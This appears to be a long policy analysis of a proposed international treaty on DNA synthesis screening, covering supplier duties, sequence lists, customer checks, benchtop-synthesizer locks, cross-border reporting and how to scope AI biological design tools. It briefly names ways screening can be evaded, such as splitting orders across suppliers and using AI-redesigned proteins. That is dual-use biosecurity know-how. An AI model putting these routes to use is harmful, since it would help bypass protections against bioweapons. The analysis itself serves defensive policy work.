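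Resellers need their own clause. According to CITI Program, NSTM-6 lets manufacturers, suppliers and outside vendors meet the requirements "individually or jointly". Joint screening is practical because the reseller knows the buyer and the manufacturer knows the sequence. It fails if each assumes the other has done the check, or if both do their part but nobody compares the results. A manufacturer that sees only the sequence cannot tell whether a pathogen gene was ordered by a vaccine company or by a firm with no laboratory. The clause should make one company responsible for the whole check and forbid it to release the order until it has seen both results.

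A definition of "supplier" that covers only sellers would miss a university facility that makes DNA for outside colleagues free of charge, but one that covers anyone who hands over synthetic DNA would include two neighboring laboratories that share a sample. A treaty could adopt the compromise in HHS's guidance, which asks both suppliers and customers to verify the recipient when they pass on a sequence of concern, but does not ask for this in ordinary sharing.

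Even a perfect definition would leave other routes open. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, also quoted by 王, notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways that do not begin with synthesis. She supports screening as one measure among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) similarly pairs synthesis screening with laboratory regulation, and treats prevention as one task alongside detection, attribution and response. The screening clause should not be stretched to cover every kind of genetic engineering, because a supplier can inspect an order but not what a laboratory does with material it already owns.

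### How short an order to check

The minimum order length for screening has fallen from 200 nucleotides in the first stage of the 2024 American framework to 50 in NSTM-6. The treaty should set both this minimum, which determines whether the supplier screens an order, and the screening window, which is the length of the stretch that the software examines at a time as it moves along the sequence. The 2024 framework first used a window of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. If a law required screening of all orders above 50 nucleotides but kept a 200-nucleotide window, suppliers could miss a short harmful stretch inside a long harmless one.

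Lower length thresholds make screening more work, because laboratories order short strands far more often than whole genes, and a short match is harder to interpret. The difficulty is usually that a dangerous bacterium and its harmless relatives have inherited many of the same genes, and a short stretch may not be enough to tell them apart. Coincidence is seldom the cause, because a strand of 50 nucleotides has about 10^30 possible sequences and two unrelated strands will almost never be identical.

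A minimum of 50 nucleotides is a reasonable compromise for now. Most primers, the short strands that laboratories use in great numbers to copy and detect DNA, have about 20 to 30 nucleotides and would stay exempt. The threshold would also cover the output of current benchtop machines, most of which fall outside the Australia Group's equipment control.

Esvelt's main criticism of NSTM-6 is that a buyer could divide a purchase into pieces below the threshold and spread them across suppliers. The second stage of the 2024 framework would have required suppliers to look for short sequences that a customer could join into a sequence of concern. A treaty should revive that duty in some form and apply it to everything a customer orders from one company over a set period, not just to each order. Companies can't see what a customer buys from their competitors, so detecting purchases split across suppliers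 depends on companies sharing information.

The parties should put whatever threshold they choose in a technical annex that they can amend without ratifying the treaty again. Screening software is improving, so a threshold that overwhelms reviewers today may be easy to apply in five years.

### What counts as a sequence of concern

The simplest definition relies on a list of organisms. Under the first stage of the 2024 framework, a sequence was of concern if its best match was a federally regulated agent or toxin or, for foreign orders, an item on the export-control list. Sequences also found in identical form in an unregulated organism were exempt. This exemption removes many false alarms by excluding the ordinary genes that a dangerous microbe shares with its harmless relatives.

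A list of this kind is clear enough that a supplier can find out in advance what the law covers, and a court can decide afterwards whether the supplier complied. But the name of an organism is only a rough guide to danger. Most genes in a listed bacterium have routine functions such as processing food, and an organism that no government has listed may carry a gene for a potent toxin.

The alternative is to define the term by what the sequence does. The second stage of the 2024 framework would have added sequences known to contribute to toxicity or disease, even if they didn't come from a regulated agent. This definition is closer to the purpose of screening, but it is harder to apply because biologists don't know what many genes do and disagree about others. A treaty that only required suppliers to screen for "harmful" sequences would leave each company to settle those disagreements, and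 the least cautious company would have the lowest costs.

Combining the two would be better, with an agreed list of organisms and toxins as the minimum and a second list of harmful functions that expands as evidence accumulates. The lists also need a rule for how closely an order must resemble an entry to count as a match, because without one, two suppliers with the same list can reach opposite decisions about the same order. NSTM-6 deals with this by having NIST maintain the matching algorithm along with the list.

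Who should maintain an international list is a more political question. NIST has the technical staff, but few governments would let an American agency decide what their companies may sell. The IGSC built its database largely from government lists, so it already works across borders. But its members would be writing their own rules. A scientific committee appointed by the parties would have more legitimacy but would probably work more slowly.

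If every change to the list needs unanimous consent, one government can block an addition. If each government can add whatever it likes and demand that foreign suppliers comply, the list could become a trade barrier, a fear developing countries have long expressed under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention. The parties could agree to amend the common minimum by a large majority and let each country add items for sales within its own territory. The common list would then be enough for sales in any country that had added nothing.

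The treaty would also need to settle how much of the list to publish. Most countries already publish a list of regulated organisms, which reveals little. A detailed catalog of sequences that described the harm each one does would help someone who wanted to cause that harm. The treaty could make the categories public and restrict the detailed entries to verified screeners, but suppliers and customers would then need a way to challenge entries they cannot see.

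### Testing screeners instead of fixing a method

Any list starts to go out of date once the parties adopt it, and governments can be slow to update one. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in November 2019 to add this family of chemicals to the treaty's schedules. The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack, even though the convention has a simplified procedure for such amendments and the parties acted quickly by diplomatic standards.

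A second problem is that a sequence can differ considerably from a listed one and still have the same function. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that some screening software failed to flag harmful proteins redesigned with AI, and that updated versions caught most of them. A rule requiring the older software, or its exact similarity cut-off, would have made that update harder to introduce.

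A performance standard avoids this because the law sets how well a screener must do on a test and lets the developer choose the method. The testing body keeps its test sequences secret and replaces them as threats change, so the requirement can become stricter without a treaty amendment. NSTM-6 adopts much of this approach by having NIST verify screeners and attack them in tests. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes the agency's program on the subject, which predates the policy.

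The standard must limit false alarms as well as missed threats. A screener that flagged every order would catch every dangerous one, but it would be useless because it wouldn't separate them from legitimate orders. Suppose a country's suppliers receive 100,000 legitimate orders a month. A false-alarm rate of 1% would send 1,000 of them to human reviewers, and a rate of 5% would send 5,000. Reviewers with that many orders to check will start to approve them without reading them properly.

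The number of test sequences also matters. If a screener catches 95 out of 100, its true success rate on similar material could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. A treaty that required "95% accuracy" without specifying how many sequences to test, or how difficult they should be, would let countries certify very different products under the same standard.

Monrad and colleagues propose a target for companies rather than software. They want 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests by 2030. This is a sensible addition, because good software does not help if staff ignore its warnings. Because the target would still leave one supplier in ten failing, and an attacker needs only one, Monrad and colleagues also want public information to be vague enough that a bad actor cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

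That aim conflicts with the public list of approved suppliers in NSTM-6. Laboratories need the list to know which suppliers they may buy from, but anyone else can use it to see which companies have not qualified. The conflict is most serious under a partial rule, which lets unapproved suppliers keep selling legally. If the law covered all suppliers, those left off the list would have to stop selling.

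Performance standards also have drawbacks. A company that fails a test whose contents are secret cannot easily defend itself in court. Developers may tune their software to the test. Many countries have no agency that could run such a test, and the choice of method is contested. EBRC (2025), an American consortium of engineering biologists, called for an enforceable screening framework and devoted an annex to the strengths and weaknesses of different ways to assess screening.

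The most workable treaty would use both a list and a test. The list would define the minimum for which a supplier is legally responsible, and the test would determine which screeners a supplier may use. Countries without a testing agency could accept screeners that another party's agency has verified, which would spare them the cost and give small suppliers access to good software. The parties would need to agree on test methods, or they will suspect one another of passing weak products.

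### Checking customers

Existing rules differ on when suppliers should check a customer. The first stage of the 2024 framework required them to verify a customer's legitimacy when a sequence was flagged. The IGSC protocol covers every customer, and NSTM-6 includes what banks call "know your customer" checks. Checking everyone costs more, but it gives investigators the customer's real name for every order, including orders that looked harmless at the time.

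The agreement should require sellers to verify every customer's identity but ask about purpose only when an order is flagged. Most buyers would then face one routine check when they open an account. Requiring a written justification for each ordinary purchase would annoy many scientists and produce standard answers that nobody reads.

Suppliers have no shared definition of "legitimate", so a treaty that used the word without defining it would spread the present inconsistency to more countries. A supplier worried about penalties might serve only famous universities and large drug companies. New firms, independent researchers and scientists in countries with few well-known institutions would then lose access, although they had done nothing wrong.

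The treaty could instead let customers satisfy the rule with any suitable combination of listed evidence, such as registration with a biosafety authority, confirmation from an employer, a license to work with the organism, or earlier research on the subject. It should also set a deadline for decisions and give refused customers the right to an explanation and a second review. The explanation may have to be brief, since a detailed one could teach a dishonest buyer what to change. Monrad and colleagues, who strongly advocate screening, include low cost and little friction for legitimate customers among their goals for 2030.

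A check at account opening does not show who is using the account three years later, so suppliers should repeat it periodically and when buying patterns change sharply. If a supplier verifies only the institution, anyone with a login can order in its name. The clause should therefore require a named individual for each order of a sequence of concern, along with someone at the institution who can confirm the work. Esvelt expects NSTM-6 to add heavily to the workload of institutional biosafety officers, and a treaty that relied on such officers would have to allow for places that have none.

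### Keeping records

The founding IGSC protocol and NSTM-6 both require suppliers to keep records for at least eight years. American guidance in 2010 justified that figure by the time limit for prosecuting certain terrorism offenses. Other countries have different limits and the figure has no special scientific basis, but it makes sense as a common minimum.

What suppliers record matters more than exactly how many years they keep it. HHS's guidance asks all parties to record transfers of sequences of concern, according to *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office responsible for emergency preparedness. This keeps the files small. But the June letter gives good reason to record all orders. According to the letter, records help when "individual sequences would not raise concern in isolation", and knowing that an order is traceable deters misuse. A supplier that kept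 only its flagged orders would have discarded the records an investigator needs in such a case.

Full records also help when screening lists go out of date. When scientists discover that a sequence is dangerous, a supplier can search its old orders for it. The supplier may have shipped the sequence years earlier, but the authorities would at least know where it went.

The objection to keeping these records is that a drug company's orders can reveal what it is developing, and a complete archive of them would attract thieves and foreign intelligence services. Storing everything in one international database would increase that risk. Each supplier should instead keep its own records in encrypted form, and a government should need a defined legal reason to see them. The clause should also say who takes over the archive if the supplier closes or changes hands. Otherwise, eight years of records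 could be lost in a bankruptcy or pass to a buyer that has not promised the customers confidentiality.

### Benchtop synthesizers

The 2024 framework dealt mainly with the sale of benchtop machines. According to NTI, NSTM-6 goes further and requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

There are two ways to build such a lock. The first is for the machine to send each sequence to an outside screener and wait for approval. This keeps the screening up to date and leaves a record outside the laboratory, but it stops working when the connection fails, and customers with commercial secrets dislike it. Encryption can reduce the privacy problem. SecureDNA, a Swiss-based screening organization, offers a service that checks sequences without revealing them to its operators. The second way is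 for the manufacturer to put the screening software inside the machine. This protects confidentiality and suits places with poor internet access, but the software becomes outdated unless the owner updates it, and a determined owner has unlimited time to tamper with it.

A treaty should require outside authorization by default and define the offline exception narrowly, by the type of work and the time since the last update. An exception for any laboratory with "security needs" would soon cover most buyers. The clause should also require manufacturers to design the lock so that removing it disables the machine, and to arrange for another screener to take over if their own service closes. Without a backup screener, one company's failure could leave its customers with expensive machines they cannot use, and governments would come under pressure to let them remove the lock.

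The machines already in laboratories are harder to deal with. According to 王, Gronvall criticizes NSTM-6 for applying only to new devices and leaving the many older ones open to misuse. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back. A treaty could require registration of existing machines and screening of anyone who buys one second-hand. Many machines also depend on chemicals supplied by their manufacturer, so a government could restrict sales of those chemicals to registered owners. This would not affect machines that run on generic chemicals, but it would cost far less than replacing every old device.

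Copying the American text would also create a problem for exports. Under NSTM-6, verified screeners report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. If an American machine in a foreign laboratory had to consult one of these screeners, American authorities could learn of a scientist's flagged order before her own government did. Many countries would refuse to buy such machines, or would insist on versions without the lock. The treaty should let the importing country choose among screeners that meet the common standard, and should require the manufacturer to support that choice before it ships the machine.

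## Sharing information about suspicious orders across borders

A supplier sees only the orders its own customers place, and a government usually hears only from suppliers on its own territory. If a company in one country refuses a buyer, the buyer can try a company in another country that doesn't know about the refusal. A buyer can also exploit this gap by spreading orders over several suppliers. National reporting requirements help only if governments share what they learn with each other.

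### What the agreement would need to add

Each country would have to name one authority to receive reports from its own suppliers and exchange them with other governments. NTI's *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis*, from around 2019, states that many countries lack a suitable authority for suppliers to report to, and treats the American practice of telling the FBI as an exception. The situation may soon improve in Europe, where the proposed Biotech Act would require companies to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours to national contact points linked to law enforcement, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

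The contact authority needs access to the police and at least one biologist who can tell a routine vaccine order from a strange one. The German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy* similarly argues for bringing technical experts into diplomatic channels. A small country could give the job to the office that already serves as its contact point for disease outbreaks under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which other countries can reach at any hour.

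The agreement could base its common form on the records that HHS already asks American suppliers to keep: the customer's name, organization and contact details, the sequence, the dates and the delivery address. The form should also record why the supplier refused the order and whether it has shipped anything. A report sent abroad should normally replace the sequence with a category, such as "gene from a listed virus", and a receiving authority that wants more detail should have to explain why it needs it.

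The hardest rule to write is the one that sets when a country must notify others of a refused order. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, estimate that their screening system, SecureDNA, would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. That is up to about 36,000 a year, and nearly all would come from laboratories with a good reason to order pathogen genes. Notifying other countries of every refusal would put thousands of honest scientists under suspicion and lead authorities to ignore the notices.

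It would be better to require a report when a supplier has refused an order after human review and a specific concern remains unresolved. The supplier would report the refusal to its own country's authority within 24 hours, and the authority would have perhaps three working days to decide whether to alert other countries. Normally it would alert the customer's country and any country where it expects the customer to try next, and would alert all parties only in the most serious cases. It should be allowed to leave out the customer's government if it suspects that government is behind the order. If the customer turns out to be legitimate, the authority should have to send a correction to everyone it alerted, because otherwise other suppliers could keep refusing that customer for years.

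### Why companies and governments hold back

Orders can expose trade secrets, so suppliers have a commercial reason, and often a contractual duty, to keep sequences confidential. In the EU, data-protection law requires a company to have a legal basis for sharing a customer's personal details, and stricter rules apply to sending them outside the EU or recording that someone may have committed a crime. Rival suppliers that exchange customer lists, or agree to refuse the same buyer, may also look like a cartel under competition law.

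The agreement can avoid much of this by sending reports through governments. Each supplier would report to its national authority, which would pass on only the minimum another country needs. A supplier that received a warning would still decide for itself whether to sell. National laws would have to expressly authorize these transfers and protect suppliers that report in good faith.

Governments also have reason to withhold information about suspicious orders because, as the newsletter ChinaTalk observed in 2026, no country likes to reveal how many potential bioterrorists it has. ChinaTalk suggested that the United States and China begin by exchanging totals, such as the number of orders screened or sent for human review, while each deals with its flagged customers privately. Totals would be an easy start for a wider agreement too, but sharing them wouldn't alert a supplier in one country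 to a buyer just turned away in another.

### How the drug-precursor system works

Governments already warn one another about shipments of precursors, the chemicals traffickers use to make illegal drugs. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a body of 13 independent experts, runs the system under a 1988 UN convention with 191 member countries and the EU. Under Article 12, an importing government can formally request advance notice of shipments of listed chemicals, which exporting governments must then give. By November 2024, 122 governments had made such a request, according to the INCB's 2024 report on precursors.

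National authorities send the notices through PEN Online, a website that INCB launched in 2006 and that only they can use. When a company plans to export a listed chemical, its national authority enters the shipment in the system. The importing country's authority then checks whether the transaction is legitimate. For some chemicals, it can also compare the amount with its own published estimate of the country's annual need. If it objects, the exporting country can suspend or stop the shipment.

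National rules differ on what happens if nobody replies. The US Drug Enforcement Administration requires 15 days' notice for listed chemicals passing through the United States and treats its own silence as approval (DEA, 2026). China requires a letter of non-objection before certain chemicals can go to particular countries. Treating silence as approval keeps trade moving when an office is understaffed, but it also lets unchecked shipments through.

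In March 2025 the system stopped three tons of a chemical that could have made an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). The chemical had come under international control only three months earlier, so the shipment might well have gone through in 2024.

In the year to November 2024, 65 exporting countries and territories sent about 34,400 notices through PEN Online, and importing governments objected to 8% of them. Most objections concerned paperwork, and most of those shipments later went ahead. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) puts the total since 2006 at about 500,000 notices, of which recipients have viewed 85%, leaving roughly 75,000 unopened. INCB is particularly concerned about registered authorities in Africa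 that rarely or never look at their notices.

More than three decades into the convention, thirteen countries still have not given INCB adequate details of an authority responsible for precursors, while others have three or more authorities with overlapping duties. Shipments can also be diverted even when people read the notices. France gave notice of a shipment of 500 kg each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine bound for Libya. INCB identified it as suspicious but believes it was diverted inside the EU.

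### Where the likeness to DNA ends

For refused DNA orders, INCB's Precursors Incident Communication System (PICS) is a closer model than PEN Online. PEN Online deals with sales that are about to go ahead, but a refused DNA order leaves no shipment to stop, and the danger is that the buyer will go to another supplier. On PICS, authorities post seizures and suspicious shipments so that investigators can link cases. By November 2024, it had more than 700 active users in 130 countries and territories, who had shared information on over 4,800 incidents.

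PICS also helps with substances that are not yet on a list. The incidents reported in its latest year involved 147 substances, and only 18 were under international control, because traffickers had switched to close chemical relatives of the listed ones. People could get around a DNA list in much the same way, by designing new sequences, so the reporting form should accept orders that worry a reviewer even if they match nothing on the list.

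Reporting to INCB is patchy, however. Only nine governments included stopped shipments in their annual returns for 2023, and most of those shipments appear to have been stopped for administrative reasons. INCB knows of others, stopped on evidence of possible diversion, that governments never reported. Negotiators of a DNA agreement should expect at least as much reluctance, because a suspected biological attack would embarrass governments more than drug smuggling does.

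A precursor notice is also easier to write because it can list a chemical and its weight without revealing anything dangerous, whereas the sequence in a DNA order may itself be a trade secret or a hazard. Laboratories can copy a tiny sample of DNA, so comparing an order's weight with a country's estimated yearly needs would not show whether the order was excessive. Speed also matters more for DNA. Suppliers deliver it within days, and a 15-day wait for every pathogen gene would disrupt vaccine research far more than a similar wait disrupts solvent shipments.

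Advance notice could still work for a small group of approved exports, such as long sequences from the most dangerous viruses. The importing authority might have two working days to object. If it did not reply, the order would go ahead if the customer held a valid permit, and should otherwise be treated as refused. The number of notices would probably be manageable, because Baum and colleagues' estimate of initial denials, which includes domestic orders, is close to the number of notices PEN Online already handles each year.

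### Checking a sequence without seeing it

Technology can resolve some of the conflict between secrecy and safety. SecureDNA compares an order with a list of hazards without showing the order to the people who run the list, or the list to the supplier. The supplier's software cuts the sequence into short overlapping pieces and converts each into a scrambled code. The hazard database contains codes made the same way, so identical pieces of DNA produce the same code and the database can report a match.

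SecureDNA adds a secret key to the scrambling, which neither the supplier nor the database holds. With ordinary scrambling, someone could scramble huge numbers of possible short sequences and look up the results. In simplified form, the software turns a piece of DNA into a number *h* and disguises it by raising it to a random power *r*. Separate computers, called key servers, raise the disguised number to the power *k*, the secret key, and send it back. The software then removes *r*, which leaves *h*^*k*, the code it sends to the database. This keeps *h* hidden from the key servers and *k* hidden from the supplier.

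Several key servers each hold a share of *k*. Baum and colleagues give an example with five servers, any three of which can do the calculation. Two can fail without stopping the service, and a thief trying to get *k* would have to break into three before the next regular change of shares. The servers also limit how many pieces anyone can check, which makes it impractical to discover the list by guessing. The database's operator can still see the approximate length of an order and, if there is a match, which hazard it matched.

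Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million base pairs of real orders from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. It denied 0.41% of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. This is encouraging, but the developers ran the test themselves, and a low false-alarm rate does not show how many dangerous sequences a system would miss.

Users still have to trust several people and organizations. No software can stop a dishonest supplier from skipping the check. Enough of the key servers must stay secure, and whoever compiles the list must choose its entries well, since few outsiders can inspect them all. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, point out that the whole system depends on the SecureDNA Foundation, which creates the key, issues the certificates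 that identify users and releases the software. They also found weaknesses in how the system's computers identified one another and reported them privately. A later version fixed the main one.

Governments may hesitate to let one Swiss foundation hold that position, even if it does good work. The parties could place key servers in several countries and jointly control the issuing of certificates. Rival countries would then not have to trust one another fully, because no single country could read the orders or open the list.

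SecureDNA could also reduce the number of refusals that need a notice. A biosafety officer can give a laboratory an electronic permit for particular hazards, which a supplier abroad can verify immediately. The certificates behind these permits pass through national biosafety authorities, so scientists in countries without one would need another route, such as the commercial vetting services that Baum and colleagues mention.

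But private screening can't replace the exchange of reports, because it only checks whether a sequence is dangerous. A supplier would still need those reports to find out whether other companies had refused the same buyer.

### Who may see the hazard list, and who hears about its faults

Secrecy matters much more for some entries than for others. In reply to Sherman and colleagues, SecureDNA's developers said that public documents already describe most known hazards, and that the entries most in need of protection are the few recent discoveries not yet widely known. An agreement that made categories public and gave verified screeners the detailed entries could therefore add a third level of access for newly found hazards. Only a small group of scientists appointed by the parties could read these entries, but suppliers everywhere could screen against them through a system like SecureDNA. National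 authorities could read the other detailed entries but would have to keep them confidential.

INCB already uses a simpler version of this. It gives national authorities its list of chemicals that are related to controlled precursors or can replace them, and the authorities can pass the list on to companies that need it. The conditions for access would have to be the same for every party. If only rich countries could read the detailed entries, others would reasonably suspect that the list served commercial interests.

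Faults in screening software need similar care, because publishing a fault shows people how to get an order past screening. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that different tools often share the same weakness, since it tends to come from new biological findings or from errors in public databases that they all use, so warning one developer is not enough. The SBRC, a consortium founded in 2024 that maintains a common definition of sequences of concern, has drawn up data-sharing agreements based on cybersecurity practice. It has coordinated responses to several possible faults, including those reported in the Microsoft-led study of redesigned proteins, and is setting up a permanent working group.

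Regular testing will reveal more faults. NIST has run monthly screening tests since August 2025 with IBBIS, SecureDNA and MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. An agreement should name a body to receive such findings in confidence, alert all affected developers at the same time and set a deadline for repairs before anyone publishes the details. The agreement should also require governments to report the faults they discover, because an intelligence agency might otherwise keep one secret for its own use and leave every supplier exposed.

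## Deciding which AI design tools to cover

Screening can stop a dangerous design only when someone tries to turn it into DNA. An agreement could also act earlier by regulating the AI tools that produce designs, but its drafters would first have to define which tools it covers. More than a thousand such tools exist. Most probably pose little danger, and developers have already made many freely available.

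### What the tools can do

The most striking evidence comes from work on bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria and not people. A team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organization, used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete phage genomes. The work appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Science* in August 2026. Kovac reports in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists* that the models had trained on the genomes of more than two million phages and that the team used the well-studied phage ΦX174 as the template.

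The researchers generated thousands of candidates and chose nearly 300 to make. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that they built 285, of which 16, about 6%, were working phages. Some killed bacteria better than ΦX174 did, and a mixture of them worked on strains that had become resistant to ΦX174. Doctors need new treatments for resistant infections, so this result is promising for medicine.

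Work on AI-designed phages is weaker evidence about viruses that infect people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory confirmed that it worked. The review treats designing a protein, writing a genome and making an organism with hazardous properties as separate achievements, so success at one doesn't imply success at the next. It also cites an analysis by Black and colleagues, who found that Evo 2's viable phages were close evolutionary relatives of known ones.

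Tools that design single proteins now produce designs that are less similar to natural proteins. ESM3, a protein model, generated a working fluorescent protein that was only 58% identical to its closest known relative. Best-match screening has the most trouble with designs this different from known proteins.

General-purpose models are also starting to do this work. Chan and colleagues note that Claude, Anthropic's language model, has designed new proteins that stuck to their targets in laboratory tests. AI agents can also run specialist tools for a user. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, is about this use. An agreement that covered only models trained on biological data would leave out agents that operate those models or do the design themselves.

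It is less clear how much any of this helps an untrained person. Chan and colleagues describe a randomized study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Both studies tested language models, not design tools, and the models in the laboratory study are now well out of date.

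### How many tools there are, and how few have safeguards

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have made the most systematic attempt to rank design tools by risk. Zakaria (2026) explains the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The researchers sorted tools into eight categories by function, including protein engineering, genome design, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogen properties. They found 1,131 tools in 76 countries (Chan and colleagues give 1,107). They then assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail, considering what each could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

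RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools it assessed were rated "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source, going by the percentages in Chan and colleagues' review, and a tool's potential for misuse in the index did not correlate with how accessible it was. Developers evidently weren't holding back the riskier tools. But the researchers chose the 57 for their advanced capabilities and variety, so the 23% rated Red may not be representative of all design tools.

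Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers more tools in less depth. Sentinel Bio funded this survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, which also includes the leading language models. Epoch used a language model to extract most of the information from published papers and checked every reported safeguard by hand. The survey found documented safeguards for 3.2% of the models and reports of pre-release tests for dangerous abilities for 2.3%.

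Most of those safeguards are in frontier language models. Epoch found them in 95% of these models and in only 1.4% of the rest, or fewer than 20 biology models. Some developers may have safeguards they didn't document. But Epoch didn't assess whether the documented ones work, and it warns that users can easily remove some of them.

Universities made most of the models. About 23% have open weights, and 3.8% can be used only through an online connection the developer controls. One model in five is a modified version of an existing model, and 58 of them build on a single family of protein models called ESM-2. Developers can therefore often add a new ability without training a model from scratch, so a rule that takes effect at the start of a large training run might not cover them.

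### Drawing the line by computing power

The EU's AI Act sets the best-known threshold for AI models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it with simulated attacks and report serious incidents.

Evo 2 is a good test of this threshold because it is among the largest biological models and its developers have published the figures needed to estimate its training compute. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of units of training data and then by six. Evo 2 reads DNA one base at a time, so each base pair counts as one unit:

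6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

This agrees with the top of the range that Epoch reports for biological models, 10^17 to 10^24. The table compares Evo 2 and RoseTTAFold, the much smaller protein-folding model, with the EU threshold and an American one. The American threshold came from a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, which set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Peppin, 2025). Moulange and colleagues give that threshold as 10^23.

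| Model | Training operations | Against the EU's 10^25 | Against the former US limit of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | about 2.2 × 10^24 | about 5 times too small | about 22 times over |
| RoseTTAFold | at most 3.7 × 10^20 | about 27,000 times too small | about 270 times too small |

Training Evo 2 took less than a quarter of the compute needed to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Even a version above the threshold might not fall under the presumption, because the Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, and a model that processes and generates only DNA sequences probably doesn't qualify. In practice, the threshold covers frontier language models, nearly all of which already have safeguards, but leaves out the biological models, almost none of which do.

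The American limit on computing power would have covered Evo 2 but not RoseTTAFold. A limit low enough to include RoseTTAFold would also cover many harmless models. More fundamentally, computing power is a poor measure of danger in biology. Epoch thinks progress in biological models depends more on the amount and quality of data, and that computing power may matter even less for the abilities relevant to misuse.

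The one advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before training begins and a regulator can check the arithmetic. It would work well as a reason to notify a government that a very large biological model is being developed, but it should not be the only criterion for deciding which tools the agreement covers.

### Data, capability, function or a list

Drafters could instead define the covered tools by their training data. Epoch identified the datasets behind 1,009 models and found that 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. A rule based on pathogen data could therefore cover a small share of tools and exempt the typical protein design tool. But vaccine researchers need the same data, and an outsider can't easily tell from a finished model what data it was trained on.

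Tested capability comes closest to what the agreement is meant to control, but nobody knows whether the agreement covers a tool until someone has tested it. The tests are also immature. Chan and colleagues point out that a model can pass some of them by using simple statistical features, such as the length of a sequence, without having learned the underlying biology. A low score isn't conclusive either, since the same model may do better after further training.

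A tool's intended function is much easier to establish, because developers know what they are building from the start. Drafters could start with the risk index's eight categories and select the few most closely tied to pathogens. But a tool can also be used for something other than its intended function. Researchers once took a model built for drug discovery and had it proposing toxic molecules within hours. Chan and colleagues rate protein design as a moderate risk by itself but a higher one when the user also has access to DNA synthesis or automated experiments, so how a tool should be treated can depend on what else its user has access to.

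A list of named tools would give developers the most certainty, but it would go out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools in the risk index had appeared in the 18 months before the research. A public list of the most dangerous tools would also help people seeking to misuse them. RAND plans to continuously update its new observatory, publishing summaries but sharing detailed assessments only with trusted government users. Epoch similarly removes information about safeguards from the public version of its database.

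These methods work better together. Developers could be required to fill in a short assessment if their tool has certain functions or uses restricted pathogen data. If an answer was worrying, the tool would get a proper test, and it would go on the list only if it showed a dangerous ability. Most developers would only have to complete the assessment, which would take an afternoon.

### The comparison with missile controls

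James Lewis doubts that anyone can yet write durable thresholds for AI. In an August 2026 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), he compares AI with missiles. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control arrangement that began in 1987, classifies missiles by range and payload, and its strictest controls apply to those that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Engineers can measure range and payload, and both are closely related to how dangerous a missile is.

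Lewis argues that an international AI agreement is premature, partly because AI is not yet well enough understood to support numerical thresholds like these. He thinks blanket bans appeal to commentators and Congress because they avoid the hard work of identifying the actual risk. He also recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

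Other sources support his view of the science. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, an account of a 2025 expert workshop held with NTI, says that scientists and policymakers do not fully understand how capable frontier models are or how much biological harm they could enable. A 2026 forum post, *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, says the field is "missing some basic measurements" of what biological models can do. Chan and colleagues call their risk tiers a heuristic, not a validated scoring system.

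The opposing arguments are not direct rebuttals of Lewis, but they weaken his conclusion. One is that the numerical thresholds in missile control have been less durable than they look. In 1993 the members extended their controls to missiles with a range of 300 km whatever their payload, because chemical and biological warheads can be light. In 2020 the United States loosened its treatment of slower drones, which the original drafters had hardly considered. The thresholds were useful for decades even though governments had to keep adjusting them.

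An agreement could also sort tools by a repeatable method instead of a single number, as the risk index's researchers did with 57 tools. Chan and colleagues likewise want risk thresholds set in advance, with heavier duties for more capable models. The agreement could set out the procedure in its main text and leave the criteria to an annex that the parties can amend, as with the minimum length for screening.

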